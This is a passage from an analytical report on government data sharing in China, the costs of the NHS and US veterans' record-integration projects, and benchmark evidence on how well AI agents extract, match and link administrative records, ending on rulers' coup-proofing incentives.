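China's leaders have repeatedly given the kind of order Glushkov wanted. Chen Jinbo's *Structural Governance of Government Data Sharing* (2025) cites a 2015 State Council document that called for sharing between government departments, after which local governments issued many rules of their own. In 2016 a party conference called for a national information-sharing system, according to China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*. The national sharing platform followed in 2017 and a Data Security Law in 2021.

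Some local orders were quite strict. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Government Data Resources* (2019) declared that government data belong to the state, which contradicts the idea that a bureau owns its data. The measures made each department head responsible for managing the department's data and included this work in the assessment of local governments' performance.

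In September 2022, a health official announced that regions were finally sharing health-code colours. That same month, the General Office of the State Council acknowledged in its *Guidelines for Building a National Integrated Government Big Data System* (2022) that data sharing was still insufficient and standards were still not uniform. Chen blames underdeveloped technology, unsuitable organisation and outdated law, and thinks a remedy has to deal with all three together.

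The Wuhan interviews help explain why the orders had so little effect. Nearly all the officials in the three studies that Zhou and colleagues combined felt obliged to share data. But Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that the rules were too broad and didn't explain how to carry them out. Nobody assessed their agencies on whether they shared, and nobody had settled who was responsible for the data once an agency handed it over. An official could therefore support sharing in general but refuse every request.

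The newest order, the State Council's (2025) Regulations on Sharing of Government Data, is more specific. Issued as Decree No. 809, it took effect on 1 August 2025. China Policy's *government data sharing administrative regulations* describes it as the first administrative regulation devoted to the subject.

Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025) reports that the regulations bar a department from collecting data again if it can do its job with data that another department shares. In principle, they also ban new systems for exchanging government data, and they require existing platforms to join one national system. The ban on repeat collection may matter more than it seems to, because it gives departments more reason to insist that others share. Previously, a department that was refused data could avoid a quarrel by collecting the same data itself, though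 this was wasteful.

China Brief reports that, according to China's Ministry of Justice, departments don't share data because they are unwilling, afraid or unable to do so. The data-sharing regulations address the fear fairly directly by making the department that requests data responsible for keeping the data secure while using them. They also encourage the use of AI and other new technologies in sharing, which might help departments that are unable to share.

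China's data sharing regulations are lenient towards agencies that don't want to share. According to Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025), each department must list its data in a catalogue and rate every entry as shareable, shareable with conditions or not shareable. It must respond to other departments' requests, but can refuse them if it gives its reasons in writing. So the agency that holds the data still makes the first decision about what to share. Having to give written reasons presumably wouldn't have stopped the officials who refused another bureau data that was on a public website.

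Trivium China describes this as an attempt to solve bureaucracy with more bureaucracy, and thinks it might work. China Brief takes the new rules as a sign that the party considers the past decade's efforts insufficient, but notes that the party has a good record of correcting policies after a poor start.

Some cities had made progress before the regulations existed. *Breaking Down Barriers to Get Government Data Moving* (Xing Can, 2025) reports that Chuzhou, a city in Anhui province, had pooled 26 billion records from 60 organisations. A new transport business there could get its licences in a day instead of half a month. This comes from the official press, and we can't tell from the figures which records the 60 organisations kept back. Licensing is also a favourable case, because the applicant wants the agencies to share.

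The requirement to give written reasons could be the most useful part of the regulations for a central government with AI agents. The evasions that Hu and colleagues describe often happened face to face and may have left no record, but an agent can read thousands of catalogues and written refusals. It could, for instance, compare every city's health bureau and find the one that refuses to release a field that all the others share. Somebody with authority over that bureau would then have to decide whether to overrule it.

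## What has it cost to join up government records without AI?

The officials interviewed in Wuhan complained about rivalry between bureaus and about having no money for sharing records, and it is hard to tell how much each limited sharing. The cost is easier to isolate in Britain and the United States, because both governments wanted to join certain records, paid for the work and let auditors publish what it cost. Their most expensive attempts involved medical records.

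### Britain's National Programme for IT

In 2002 the UK government launched the National Programme for IT, which was meant to give every patient in England's National Health Service (NHS) an electronic record that hospitals and family doctors could share. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the government expected to spend £11.4 billion on the programme and had spent £6.4 billion by March 2011.

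The Department of Health had signed ten-year contracts worth about £5 billion with four suppliers, who were to install standard record systems region by region. Every trust was supposed to have a system by the end of 2007. By March 2011 the supplier for the north, midlands and east had delivered 10 of 97 hospital systems and none of 35 mental health systems. Two of the four suppliers had left. One of them, Fujitsu, lost its contract in 2008 after ten months of negotiations in which it and the department disagreed about whether the requested changes were repairs or new requirements.

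Some parts of the programme worked. A broadband network and a system for sharing X-rays reached every NHS organisation that was due to have them. An X-ray is probably easier to share than a medical history because hospitals don't have to agree on what each field in a record means.

In 2009 the department stopped trying to replace every hospital's system and decided instead to link many of the existing ones. It estimated that making the systems compatible would cost at least £220 million, about 2 per cent of the whole programme. The true figure may have been much higher. The Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that the department couldn't say what local organisations would have to pay to connect (*MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS*, UK Parliament, 2011). But even five times the £220 million would have been small next to the roughly £7 billion budgeted for buying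 and installing record systems.

The committee called the "one-size-fits-all" approach unworkable. It found that the department was paying the supplier BT £9 million per site for systems that NHS organisations outside the programme had bought for under £2 million. The government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the programme. In UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013), the committee said officials had failed to understand how complex the work was and how hard it would be to persuade trusts to accept nationally bought systems. The department had promised one supplier 160 trusts but couldn't find enough willing to take the supplier's system.

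The British case is an imperfect measure of cost, because some of the trouble came from unwilling hospitals. But much of their resistance, like that of the Soviet ministries before them, was to having their own software replaced.

The department's last cost forecast was £9.8 billion, which excluded some large future costs. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* compares this with £10.7 billion in expected benefits, about two-thirds of which had yet to appear.

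### Military and veterans' records in the United States

The Department of Defense treats American service members, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) treats many of them after they leave. About five million people were receiving care from both in 2014, and the two departments had been trying to share records since 1998. In 2011 they agreed to build a single system. Their earlier study had found that more than 97 per cent of their requirements for inpatient care were the same.

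GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, says the departments' joint office estimated in 2012 that the system would cost $29 billion up to 2029, with $9 billion to acquire it and $20 billion to run it. In February 2013 the departments dropped the plan, citing cost and delay. The joint office had spent about $564 million by that June. The auditors found that the office had lacked control over its own money and staff. They also found that the departments had never checked whether their new plan, to run two systems and exchange data between them, would be cheaper.

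A medical centre in North Chicago is a cleaner test of the technical cost. The two departments merged their facilities there in 2010, with one workforce, one source of funding and one line of command, and both wanted their record systems to work together. Staff were supposed to log in once to see both systems, register a patient in both at the same time, and place orders from either. None of this worked on opening day. The single login and joint registration arrived two months later, but by March 2012 the departments had spent about $122 million on the centre's IT and still couldn't pass pharmacy orders between the two systems.

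In 2017 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decided to buy the commercial health record system the military was already installing. The military finished its installation in March 2024. VA paused its own rollout in 2023 after complaints from veterans and clinicians, restarted it in 2026 and hopes to reach about 170 sites by 2031. In *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, Harris (2026) told Congress that VA had abandoned three earlier attempts to modernise its records since 2001, and had fully carried out only four of auditors' 18 recommendations on the current one.

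Oliverio reports in *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion* that VA now expects to spend about $48 billion on this attempt. VA has also raised the maximum it could pay under its main contract from about $10 billion to $27 billion, though it has not spent that much so far.

The police have also had trouble joining records, though medical records may be harder to join than most. GAO's *Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2006) examines Trilogy, an upgrade of the FBI's computers that began in 2001 and cost nearly $537 million. The FBI got its new infrastructure but failed to upgrade the software its investigators used.

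### How often projects go wrong

These failures are famous partly because they were so bad. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) analysed 1,355 public-sector IT projects, averaging $130 million each. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24 per cent longer than planned.

The danger is in the minority of IT projects that go far over budget. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that one project in six went over budget by an average of 200 per cent. Those projects alone would add about 33 percentage points (200 divided by 6) to the average overrun of the whole sample.

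Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied a larger sample of 5,392 projects and found that overruns follow a power law. The chance of an overrun bigger than x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant, so each doubling of x reduces the chance by the same factor. If α were 1, an overrun above 400 per cent would be half as likely as one above 200 per cent. Managers who assume a bell curve would expect overruns that large to be far rarer.

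A government therefore can't use the typical project's cost to budget for one huge integration project. It might do better with many small projects, since a failed link between two bureaus wastes little money. AI agents could make small projects more practical if they reduce the need for a national standard that everybody has to adopt first.

### Nanhai and Estonia

The cost also depends on how many connections a government has to build. Nanhai, a district of Foshan in southern China, set up a Data Coordination Bureau that reportedly consolidated data from 65 departments and agencies within a year. Linking every pair of them directly would have taken 65 × 64 / 2 = 2,080 links, while a central hub needed 65. If every link cost the same, the hub would cost one thirty-second as much.

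The Nanhai story comes from GIJN's *Why Open Data Is Good For China*, which relies on a 2015 report in *South Reviews* and gives no cost. "Consolidated" could mean anything from full databases to a few tables per department. But the speed is plausible, because all 65 departments belonged to the same district government, which could order them to take part. The speed is also consistent with the health codes.

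Fujian province has since done something similar on a larger scale. Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025) reports that Fujian has connected more than 2,000 provincial and municipal systems to one platform. Linking every pair of 2,000 systems directly would take almost two million links. Here too it is hard to know how much each system shares. The platform offers more than 40,000 data catalogues but only about 6,500 interfaces through which software can fetch data.

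Since 2001, Estonia has connected its agencies through an exchange system called X-Road, which lets each agency keep its own database. Each agency connects through a gateway called a security server. When a police officer checks a driving licence, the police gateway signs and encrypts the query and sends it over the internet to the transport agency's gateway, which checks whether the police have permission to request that information. The answer returns by the same route, and both gateways log the exchange. A central server gives the gateways a list of genuine members, but the data never pass through it. Each agency also needs an adapter, software that translates between its own system and X-Road's message format.

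X-Road has no single cost figure to compare with the NHS's, because the agencies that use it pay much of the cost of connecting their own systems. Estonia released the core code in 2016 for anyone to use for free, so the shared software is unlikely to be the main expense for a government adopting X-Road. That government would still have to pay for the adapters, clean up its databases and keep the system running.

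Estonia also started from an unusually good position. It has only about 1.3 million people, its agencies identify residents by a common personal code, and it had few old computer systems to preserve when it regained independence in 1991. Installing the same gateways in Britain would not replace its old databases.

Neither a hub nor a set of gateways reduces the number of permissions agencies need from one another. If each of 65 agencies wanted to read the records of all the others, they would need 65 × 64 = 4,160 permissions, because the tax bureau's right to read police records doesn't give the police a right to read tax records. If only the central government wanted to read all the records, it would need 65. Central control therefore requires much less negotiation than general sharing, if the centre can get those 65 permissions at all.

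### What the money pays for

The British government still had much of this work to do when it surveyed 120 public organisations for its *State of digital government review* (2025). An estimated 28 per cent of systems in central government departments were "legacy" technology, for example because the supplier no longer supported them or nobody could update them. In some police forces the share was as high as 70 per cent. Seventy per cent of respondents said their data were not well coordinated or interoperable. Many organisations lacked a standard way to connect their systems and had to build each link individually.

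The work of joining records has at least seven parts. Auditors usually record who received the money instead of which task it paid for, so nobody can read the price of each part off the British or American accounts. But the sources do show what each kind of work involves:

| Part of the work | An example from Britain or the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping fields | Caseworkers retype online pension claims into several old systems | UK government |
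| Cleaning records | Clinicians had trouble with the quality of the data VA moved to its new system | Harris |
| Matching people | A free tool from the Ministry of Justice can link a million records a minute | UK government |
| Rewriting old software | VA's old system had 104 applications, customised at all 128 sites | GAO |
| Negotiating agreements | Data-sharing agreements are "often laboriously agreed" and hard to enforce | UK government |
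| Retraining staff | A congressman said some new VA employees couldn't document care for two to four weeks | Oliverio |
| Upkeep | Some organisations spend 70–85 per cent of their technology budgets on it | UK government |

AI seems best suited to mapping fields, cleaning records and rewriting old software, which have traditionally taken a lot of skilled labour. The computing needed to match people is already cheap, as the Ministry of Justice's tool shows, so most of the remaining expense is in deciding what to do about doubtful matches. AI could draft a data-sharing agreement in minutes, but the agencies would still have to agree on who is liable for a leak.

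Upkeep is harder to classify. It made up 69 per cent of the estimate for the joint military and veterans' system but only 23 per cent of VA's latest estimate, partly because the two estimates cover different periods. Some upkeep is technical work that AI could do. When an agency adds a field to a form, for example, every link that depends on the form may need repair. Other upkeep spending goes on electricity, licences and equipment, which AI would not make much cheaper.

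### How much could AI save?

Suppose that a share *s* of a project's cost is technical work that AI can do, and that AI makes this work *k* times cheaper. The project then costs this fraction of what it did before:

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

If AI makes the technical work 20 times cheaper and that work is 40 per cent of the cost (*s* = 0.4), the new cost is 0.6 + 0.02, or 62 per cent of the old one. Even if the technical work were free, 60 per cent of the cost would remain. If the technical work is 90 per cent of the cost, the new cost is 14.5 per cent of the old one. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that *s* can matter more than *k*.

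Published accounts allow a rough estimate of *s* for projects that replace old systems. Harris breaks down the $13.84 billion that VA committed between fiscal year 2018 and early 2025. The main contract accounted for 42 per cent, IT infrastructure for 24 per cent, the department's health administration for 21 per cent and programme management for 11 per cent. In the NHS programme, payments to the suppliers of care record systems made up 41 per cent of the expected total. If spending on these contracts is close to spending on the technical work, *s* was about 0.4 in both countries.

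The stand-in is crude. VA's contract also covers licences, hosting and training, which would make the true share lower, but the departments' own staff presumably did some technical work that the accounts list elsewhere, which would make it higher. Official totals can also miss costs that fall on other budgets. The VA inspector general's *Unreliable Information Technology Infrastructure Cost Estimates* (2021) found that VA had not told Congress about roughly $2.5 billion in other IT upgrades, because the office in charge left out costs that other parts of VA would bear.

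In a project that only links existing systems, *s* could be much higher. The North Chicago centre was already under a single management, so most of its $122 million probably went on technical work. If *s* was 90 per cent and AI made that work 20 times cheaper, the project would have cost about $18 million. *s* may also have been high in Nanhai, since the district government could order its departments to cooperate.

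The formula also assumes that the government carries out the same project for less money. The NHS and VA were replacing the software that doctors and nurses use all day, so they had to win over hospitals and retrain staff. An authoritarian government that only wants the information its agencies hold could keep their existing software and have an AI agent read the records where they are. That would also remove much of the non-technical cost, so the saving would be larger than the formula implies.

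AI might also lower the standard that records have to meet. In its 2014 report, GAO ranked shared records by how much a computer could do with them. The top level was data that software could act on, for instance by warning a doctor about an allergy. Free text ranked lower because a person had to search through it, and paper ranked last. Much of the work of integration was raising records from one level to the next. An AI agent that can find the allergy in a doctor's typed note makes some of that work unnecessary.

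But somebody has to check the AI's work, which adds a cost. If checking costs a fraction *v* of the original budget, the formula becomes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* + *v*. With *s* at 0.9, *k* at 20 and *v* at 0.1, the new cost rises from 14.5 to 24.5 per cent of the old one. How much checking a government needs depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much the government cares about the errors. A hospital can't tolerate one patient's allergies appearing on another's record, whereas a police force looking for suspects might accept many false matches and let the people wrongly matched bear the consequences.

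Savings like these might matter less in China than in poorer authoritarian states. China had paid for a national data-sharing platform before the pandemic, and the health codes still didn't connect properly, so money was probably not the main obstacle. A government with few programmers and little money for consultants may never have been able to attempt such a platform, so cheap AI agents could make a bigger difference there.

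## How well can AI reconcile incompatible records?

The more reliably AI reconciles records, the more a government saves by using it, because people have to find and fix its mistakes. Reconciling records can involve up to five tasks. To assemble the eight agencies' records on the woman who moved to the city, an AI agent would have to extract facts from documents such as the scanned page, match the agencies' fields (schema matching), identify which entries concern her (record linkage) and resolve contradictions between them. It might also have to translate old software, since sometimes only the program that wrote a record shows what its codes mean.

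### Extracting facts from documents

Extraction means turning text or images into values that a database can hold. It is hard to automate because people write the same fact in many ways. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading agents on 104 questions about 17 collections of data. One collection contained patents, with dates in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the agents answered any of the patent questions correctly.

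The agents could presumably have read each of those dates, but they nearly always wrote a fixed search pattern and ran it over the whole column instead. No pattern they wrote covered every form. In a set of cancer records, a pattern for "MALE" also matched the end of "FEMALE", so patients were listed under the wrong sex. Having a language model read every entry would probably avoid such errors but cost more.

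Checking the extracted data can also require record linkage. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compares language models' transcription of physicians' directory entries with manual data entry. Before the researchers could score individual fields, they had to link the software's records to the manually entered ones, using page numbers and physicians' names.

### Matching fields

The simplest schema-matching software compares column names. It can pair "tracks_track-name" with "tracks", but not one music database's "imprint" with another's "label", though both mean the record company. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could do better. They had it combine three datasets about video games, three about companies and three about music, and compared its work with that of graduate students on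 a data integration course.

GPT-5.2 and the students both found all 67 correct matches between columns. Software that compared column names had an F1 score of 0.32 out of 1. F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. Two of the datasets had column names such as "Attribute_1", so GPT-5.2 had to rely on the columns' contents. For instance, it distinguished companies' assets from their revenue by the size of the numbers.

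These tables were easy to match in some respects, because each dataset was a single table of five to ten columns and each column had at most one counterpart. A government database may spread one person's details over dozens of tables, or split an address into four fields when another agency uses one. *LLMATCH* (2025) found that methods using language models also performed well on complex schemas, even with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which were far weaker than today's models. *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models beat an established matching tool on hospital data, where medical knowledge helps. It also reports that people still have to check the proposed matches in real projects.

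A person who would need a week to match a thousand fields by hand may be able to validate a list of proposed matches much faster, though perhaps less carefully.

### How record linkage works

Record linkage has a standard mathematical treatment, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Software compares two records field by field and asks how much each agreement should raise the odds that they concern the same person. The answer depends on two probabilities:

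- *m*, the chance that the field agrees if the records concern the same person
- *u*, the chance that it agrees if they concern different people

Each field that agrees multiplies the odds by *m*/*u*, and each field that disagrees multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is usually well below 1.

Suppose two agencies each hold a file on the same million people, with no common number. There are a trillion ways to pair a record from one file with a record from the other, and only a million of those pairs are right. The odds that a random pair is a true match are therefore about 1 to 1,000,000. With some plausible values for *m* and *u*, three agreements change those odds as follows:

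| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | Multiplies the odds by | Odds of a match afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/25,000 | 24,250 | About 1 to 41 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | About 2.3 to 1 |
| Town | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | About 104 to 1 |

The values of *m* are below 1 because clerks make mistakes and people marry and move. Birth dates are so informative because two strangers rarely share one of the about 25,000 days in a 68-year span.

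At odds of 104 to 1, the match is right 99 per cent of the time. Across both files, though, about 8,000 wrong pairs would agree on all three fields, along with about 829,000 right ones. The other 171,000 people's records would disagree on at least one field.

The woman in the example would probably be among those 171,000, because she moved. If her birth date and surname agree but her town doesn't, the odds of a match fall from 2.3 to 1 to about 1 to 4. The courts' record of her is even harder to match, because it misspells her name and gives only her year of birth. Agreement on the year multiplies the odds by about 66, compared with 24,250 for a full birth date. Even if her surname and town also agreed, the odds would be about 1 to 3.5, because roughly three other people in the file would share all three details with her.

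This calculation assumes that, once we know whether two records concern the same person, agreement on one field doesn't change the probability of agreement on another. Real records often violate this assumption. In a village where most families have the same surname, two different residents are likely to agree on both town and surname, so counting these as separate evidence overstates the odds of a match. Records of twins who live together agree on all three fields. A few surnames are also very common in China, which makes *u* larger. If *u* for surnames were 0.04 instead of 0.01, agreement on all three fields would give odds of about 26 to 1.

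### What language models add to linkage

Older software combines this model with a measure of how similarly two names are spelled, which can mislead. In an example from Dasanaike (2026), *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, "Robert" and "Roberta" get a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1, although they are almost certainly different people, while "Robert" and "Bob" get 0.50. A language model can connect "Robert" with "Bob" because its training text contains many examples of the nickname.

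Dasanaike built a method for linking records with language models and compared it with older software, including Splink, the free tool from Britain's Ministry of Justice. In one test, each method had to find North Carolina voters whose address had changed between 2023 and 2025 among a million voters, using only names and birth years. Every method linked nearly all of them correctly, which left language models almost no room to improve. In a controlled test with misspellings, nicknames and missing values, the older methods also did about as well as the new one.

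The older methods failed when names were in different scripts or when somebody had typed the surname in the first-name column. When linking Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Russian names to their English forms, they found few of the correct matches, while Dasanaike's method found many. If this carries over to government registers, AI may help little with most citizens' records but more with those of people whose names officials write in several ways, such as foreigners and some ethnic minorities.

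In another version of the voter test, one in five voters had no matching record. Without labelled examples to set the cutoff for accepting a match, the older methods did better than the language models. This is a serious weakness for a state that searches its files for named people, because many of them will have no record in a given database. The software then has to return nothing instead of the most similar record, which belongs to someone else.

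Steiner and Bizer had GPT-5.2 label a few thousand pairs of records as matching or not, then trained ordinary software on those labels. The software averaged an F1 score of 0.937, against 0.916 when trained on labels made by students. The model's labels cost $4.95 for all three case studies, whereas having it judge every candidate pair would have cost about $466. The model took about two hours to set up the whole process for one case study, compared with at least 19 hours of work for the students.

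Larger models aren't always better at matching records. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained 1,215 record-matching models on nine datasets of products, software, publications, books and films. The larger models relied more on patterns that happened to work in the training data, and could do worse when the new data differed. Models that generated their answer as text coped best with unfamiliar data. That is encouraging for governments, since every bureau's database is unfamiliar at first, but none of the nine datasets held records of people.

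Benchmark scores also overstate the software's accuracy because benchmarks contain far fewer non-matching pairs than real files do. A widely used set of product listings described in *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) has 1,028 matching pairs and 8,547 non-matching ones. A program that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the non-matching pairs would make about 85 mistakes. If it compared all trillion pairs in the two population files, the same error rate would produce 10 billion mistakes. In practice, software first discards most pairs with a simple test, such as whether the birth years are close, but the remaining pairs are the ones it is most likely to mistake for matches.

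### Contradictions and differences in meaning

Once an agent has linked the records, it has to decide what to do when they disagree. It could keep the newest value, keep the most common one or trust one agency over the others. Steiner and Bizer had GPT-5.2 check some examples on the web and then choose such rules. Its rules gave the right value 77 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for rules chosen with examples that students had checked. The tests covered only 15 to 23 items per case study, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

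Almost all of the difference came from the companies. The datasets recorded each company's headquarters and earnings as of some past date, while the model looked for current values. Government records have the same problem. If two agencies have different addresses for the woman, both may have been right when they were entered, and an agent that keeps only the newer one deletes the evidence that she moved.

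GPT-5.2 also worked with well-known examples, such as The Beatles and Apple, because their details are easy to look up. An agent can't check a factory worker's address on the web, so it would have to compare government records with each other. These may all repeat the same mistake, even if nobody falsified anything.

Differences in meaning are harder to handle than contradictions because an agent may not notice them. Language models are good at recognising that two words mean the same thing. In another of Dasanaike's tests, software had to assign occupations that census takers recorded in 1940 to official categories, such as "minister" to "Clergymen". Spelling doesn't help with this task, and methods built on language models did far better than older ones.

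But agencies sometimes define the same word differently. Suppose the tax bureau counts a person as unemployed if she reported no income, while the social insurance fund counts her only if she claimed a benefit. She could be unemployed in one database and not in the other without either being wrong. An agent that merged the two columns would produce a number that neither agency could defend. Farrell and Shalizi had this danger in mind when they warned about smooth translations. The agent could avoid this mistake if somebody had written the rules down where it could read them, but in many offices only the staff know them.

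### Translating old code

Some rules exist only in software. A program from the 1990s might store "7" for people who left the district and change it to "0" if they came back, with no manual explaining either number. An AI agent could read the program, rewrite it in a modern language and run both versions on the same records to check whether the results match.

AI has improved fastest at tasks like reconciling records, where a computer can check the answer. The evaluation group METR rates the difficulty of the tasks it gives AI models by how long people took to do them. On METR's original measure, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR updated the measure with much longer tasks and found that rapid improvement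 was continuing (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

METR's agents were weaker when a task called for judgement. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Deciding whether two agencies mean the same thing by "resident" takes less judgement than designing a test, but no program can check the answer by running both definitions and comparing the results.

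There is also a dispute about how well such measurements predict ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Work on old government software is probably more like the messy work inside companies than like a benchmark, though AI limited to much shorter tasks could still translate many small programs.

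### A shared database or a new search each time

To build a shared database, engineers copy every agency's records into one place, convert them to a single format and link them in advance. Everyone then gets the same answer to the same question, and correcting a bad link fixes it for all later users. But someone has to choose the format before anyone can query the database, and the copies go out of date unless the agencies keep sending new ones.

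An agent can instead leave the records where they are. When an official asks a question, the agent queries each database in its own format, matches only the fields relevant to the question and reconciles the answers. To find out whether the woman paid tax in the year she was in hospital, it might need only six fields from two systems. The agencies don't have to agree on a standard first, so none can delay the project by objecting to one. Estonia's X-Road also leaves records with the agencies, but they all have to use its message format.

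The agent still needs permission to use both systems. Querying may leave bureaus with more control than a shared database does, because a bureau can log every request and close the agent's account, but it can't take back a copy of its data. Bureaus might therefore accept an agent more readily, while the central government might want copies.

Ma and colleagues' questions test exactly this kind of querying. All 104 required an agent to use at least two databases, and nearly three-quarters involved identifiers in mismatched formats, such as "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another. The agents did as follows:

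| Agent's model | Correct on a single attempt | Cost of 520 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | $705 |

The best agent cost less than a dollar an attempt, which is negligible compared with the cost of a civil servant's time. But it was wrong on more than four attempts in ten. Newer models would probably do better, though the scoring was generous because it accepted responses that contained the right answer even if they also contained wrong information.

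Among the completed attempts that gave a wrong answer, only about 11 per cent failed because the agent chose the wrong data. In 57 per cent, the agent had a sound plan but carried it out incorrectly, and in 31 per cent the plan could not have worked. These percentages are rough, because another language model classified the failures and a human reviewer fully agreed with it on only two-thirds of a sample. However, the reviewer ranked the types of failure in the same order.

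No agent got above 70 per cent even when Ma and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was right. The gap between 57 and 70 per cent means that an agent sometimes answered the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. This is a disadvantage compared with a shared database, because two officials who ask the same question about the same woman could get different answers and not know which to believe.

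An agent could reduce the problem by saving and reusing the field matches it works out, so that it or a human has to check each match only once. Over time, the government would build up something like a common standard without having to negotiate one.

Finding the right databases gets harder as the number of databases grows. *DSABench* (2026) has 815 tasks in which an agent must work out which databases it needs, typically about three, from a catalogue of 11 to 166. It does not cover access control, changes to database structure over time or high-stakes decisions, all of which a government would have to deal with.

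According to Ma and colleagues, thousands of OpenAI employees already use an internal agent to query 70,000 datasets totaling 600 petabytes. That is likely much more data than 65 departments in Nanhai had. But OpenAI owns all 70,000 datasets and can give its agent permission to read them.

### Tests on government records

Some of these experiments used real government records, including North Carolina voter files and 1940 census entries. Ma and colleagues also included ten questions about American federal spending, with the data split among four database systems. GPT-5.5 answered correctly on 50 per cent of attempts, Gemini on 40 per cent and Claude on 34 per cent.

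However, the researchers added the errors and inconsistencies to the spending data themselves. They swapped similar characters in the award numbers, such as 0 and O, and rewrote amounts of money in several styles, including "one million five hundred thousand dollars". Real agencies' errors may be milder, but they are also less random, because a clerk who misunderstands a form will make the same mistake on it for years.

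For the spending questions in the main experiment, the researchers told the agents that the award numbers were corrupted, and the agents worked hard to repair them. When the researchers withheld this hint, the agents never discovered the problem, did less work and returned wrong answers. This failure is worrying because a search that misses half the records looks the same to an official as one that finds them all.

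*Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data* (2025) describes linking agencies' records by name and birth date without language models. Each agency scrambles these details before sharing them, but researchers can still measure how similar two records are. This could reassure an agency that is afraid to release names. However, the agencies have to agree on how to scramble the data, so they still need a common standard.

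None of these experiments had an agent work with the live systems of several agencies, where it would have to deal with passwords, undocumented codes and uncooperative staff. The results are therefore better evidence about what an agent could do with government records once it had them than about whether it could run a project across several agencies.

### How wrong matches spread

Wrong matches do more damage as more databases are joined. Joining eight agencies' records on one person takes at least seven links. If each link is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all seven are right about 93 per cent of the time (0.99 to the seventh power). Among a million people, nearly 70,000 would have a file containing somebody else's record.

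One false match can also lead to others. Once the woman's file includes her cousin's employment record, it also contains the cousin's employer and address, which match other records about the cousin. Software that trusts the combined file may then add those records too. Steiner and Bizer found that false matches combined unrelated entries into groups with more records than there were datasets. They fixed this by allowing each group at most one record from each dataset.

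That rule catches a group that has grown too large, but not a swap. If the cousin's tax record has replaced the woman's, the file still has one record from each of the eight agencies and looks complete. An official reading it would see a job the woman never held. Somebody who knew her would notice, but a central government that relies on the file presumably has no such person to ask.

Keeping the original records and the evidence for each link makes mistakes easier to undo. An agent that reconciles records anew for every question never creates a permanent merged file, so a mistake in one answer has no lasting effect unless an official acts on that answer or saves it.

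### China's identity numbers

Much of this difficulty disappears if both databases contain a national identity number. Suppose the numbers match in 99 per cent of pairs of records that belong to the same person and, because of typing errors, in one in a billion pairs that belong to different people. A match then multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by 990 million. In the example of two files with a million people each, it would move the odds from a million to one against to about 990 to one in favour, which is stronger evidence than birth date, surname and town together.

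Every Chinese citizen has a national ID number, so AI is less useful for matching people's records in China than in Britain or the United States, where agencies often have to rely on names and birth dates. But as the health codes and social credit files showed, a common number doesn't make agencies share their records.

The number helps only if an agency shares it, and the agencies that Hu and colleagues studied often withheld it. If the remaining fields included names, birth dates and towns, existing linkage software such as Splink could still match most of the records without a language model, so withholding the number would do less to prevent matching than it seems to. But no matching technique can reconstruct the other data the agencies withheld, such as location records.

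In China, AI is therefore likely to contribute more to extraction and schema matching than to linking records of the same person. Identity numbers can link those records, but a central government that had every citizen's number in every database would still need to know what each bureau meant by "resident". It would also hold a lot of text that mentions people without their numbers, such as complaints, inspection reports and village officials' notes. Older software could do very little with such text. Language models can read it, but in Ma and colleagues' test the agents did worst on some of the collections where the answers were buried in free text.

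## Would rulers want a state whose records are joined?

Rulers have themselves created some of the barriers that keep bureaus from seeing one another's records, even though these barriers also make it harder for a ruler to search all the records. Anyone who can search the whole state's records could use what they find against the ruler, and many rulers have accepted knowing less in return for being harder to overthrow. So even a dictator whom no bureau would dare refuse might not order the bureaus to open their files to an AI agent.

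### The coercive dilemma

An authoritarian ruler needs security services strong enough to put down an uprising, but services that strong may also be able to remove him. Arranging the services so that none of them can do so, often by dividing them, is what political scientists call coup-proofing. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that rulers face a "coercive dilemma" as a result. Protection against a coup calls for several services with overlapping jobs, recruited from a narrow group the ruler trusts, while protection against popular unrest calls for a unified apparatus that recruits widely and so hears more from the public. No design is best against both threats, and Greitens finds that rulers build for whichever looks worse when they take power.

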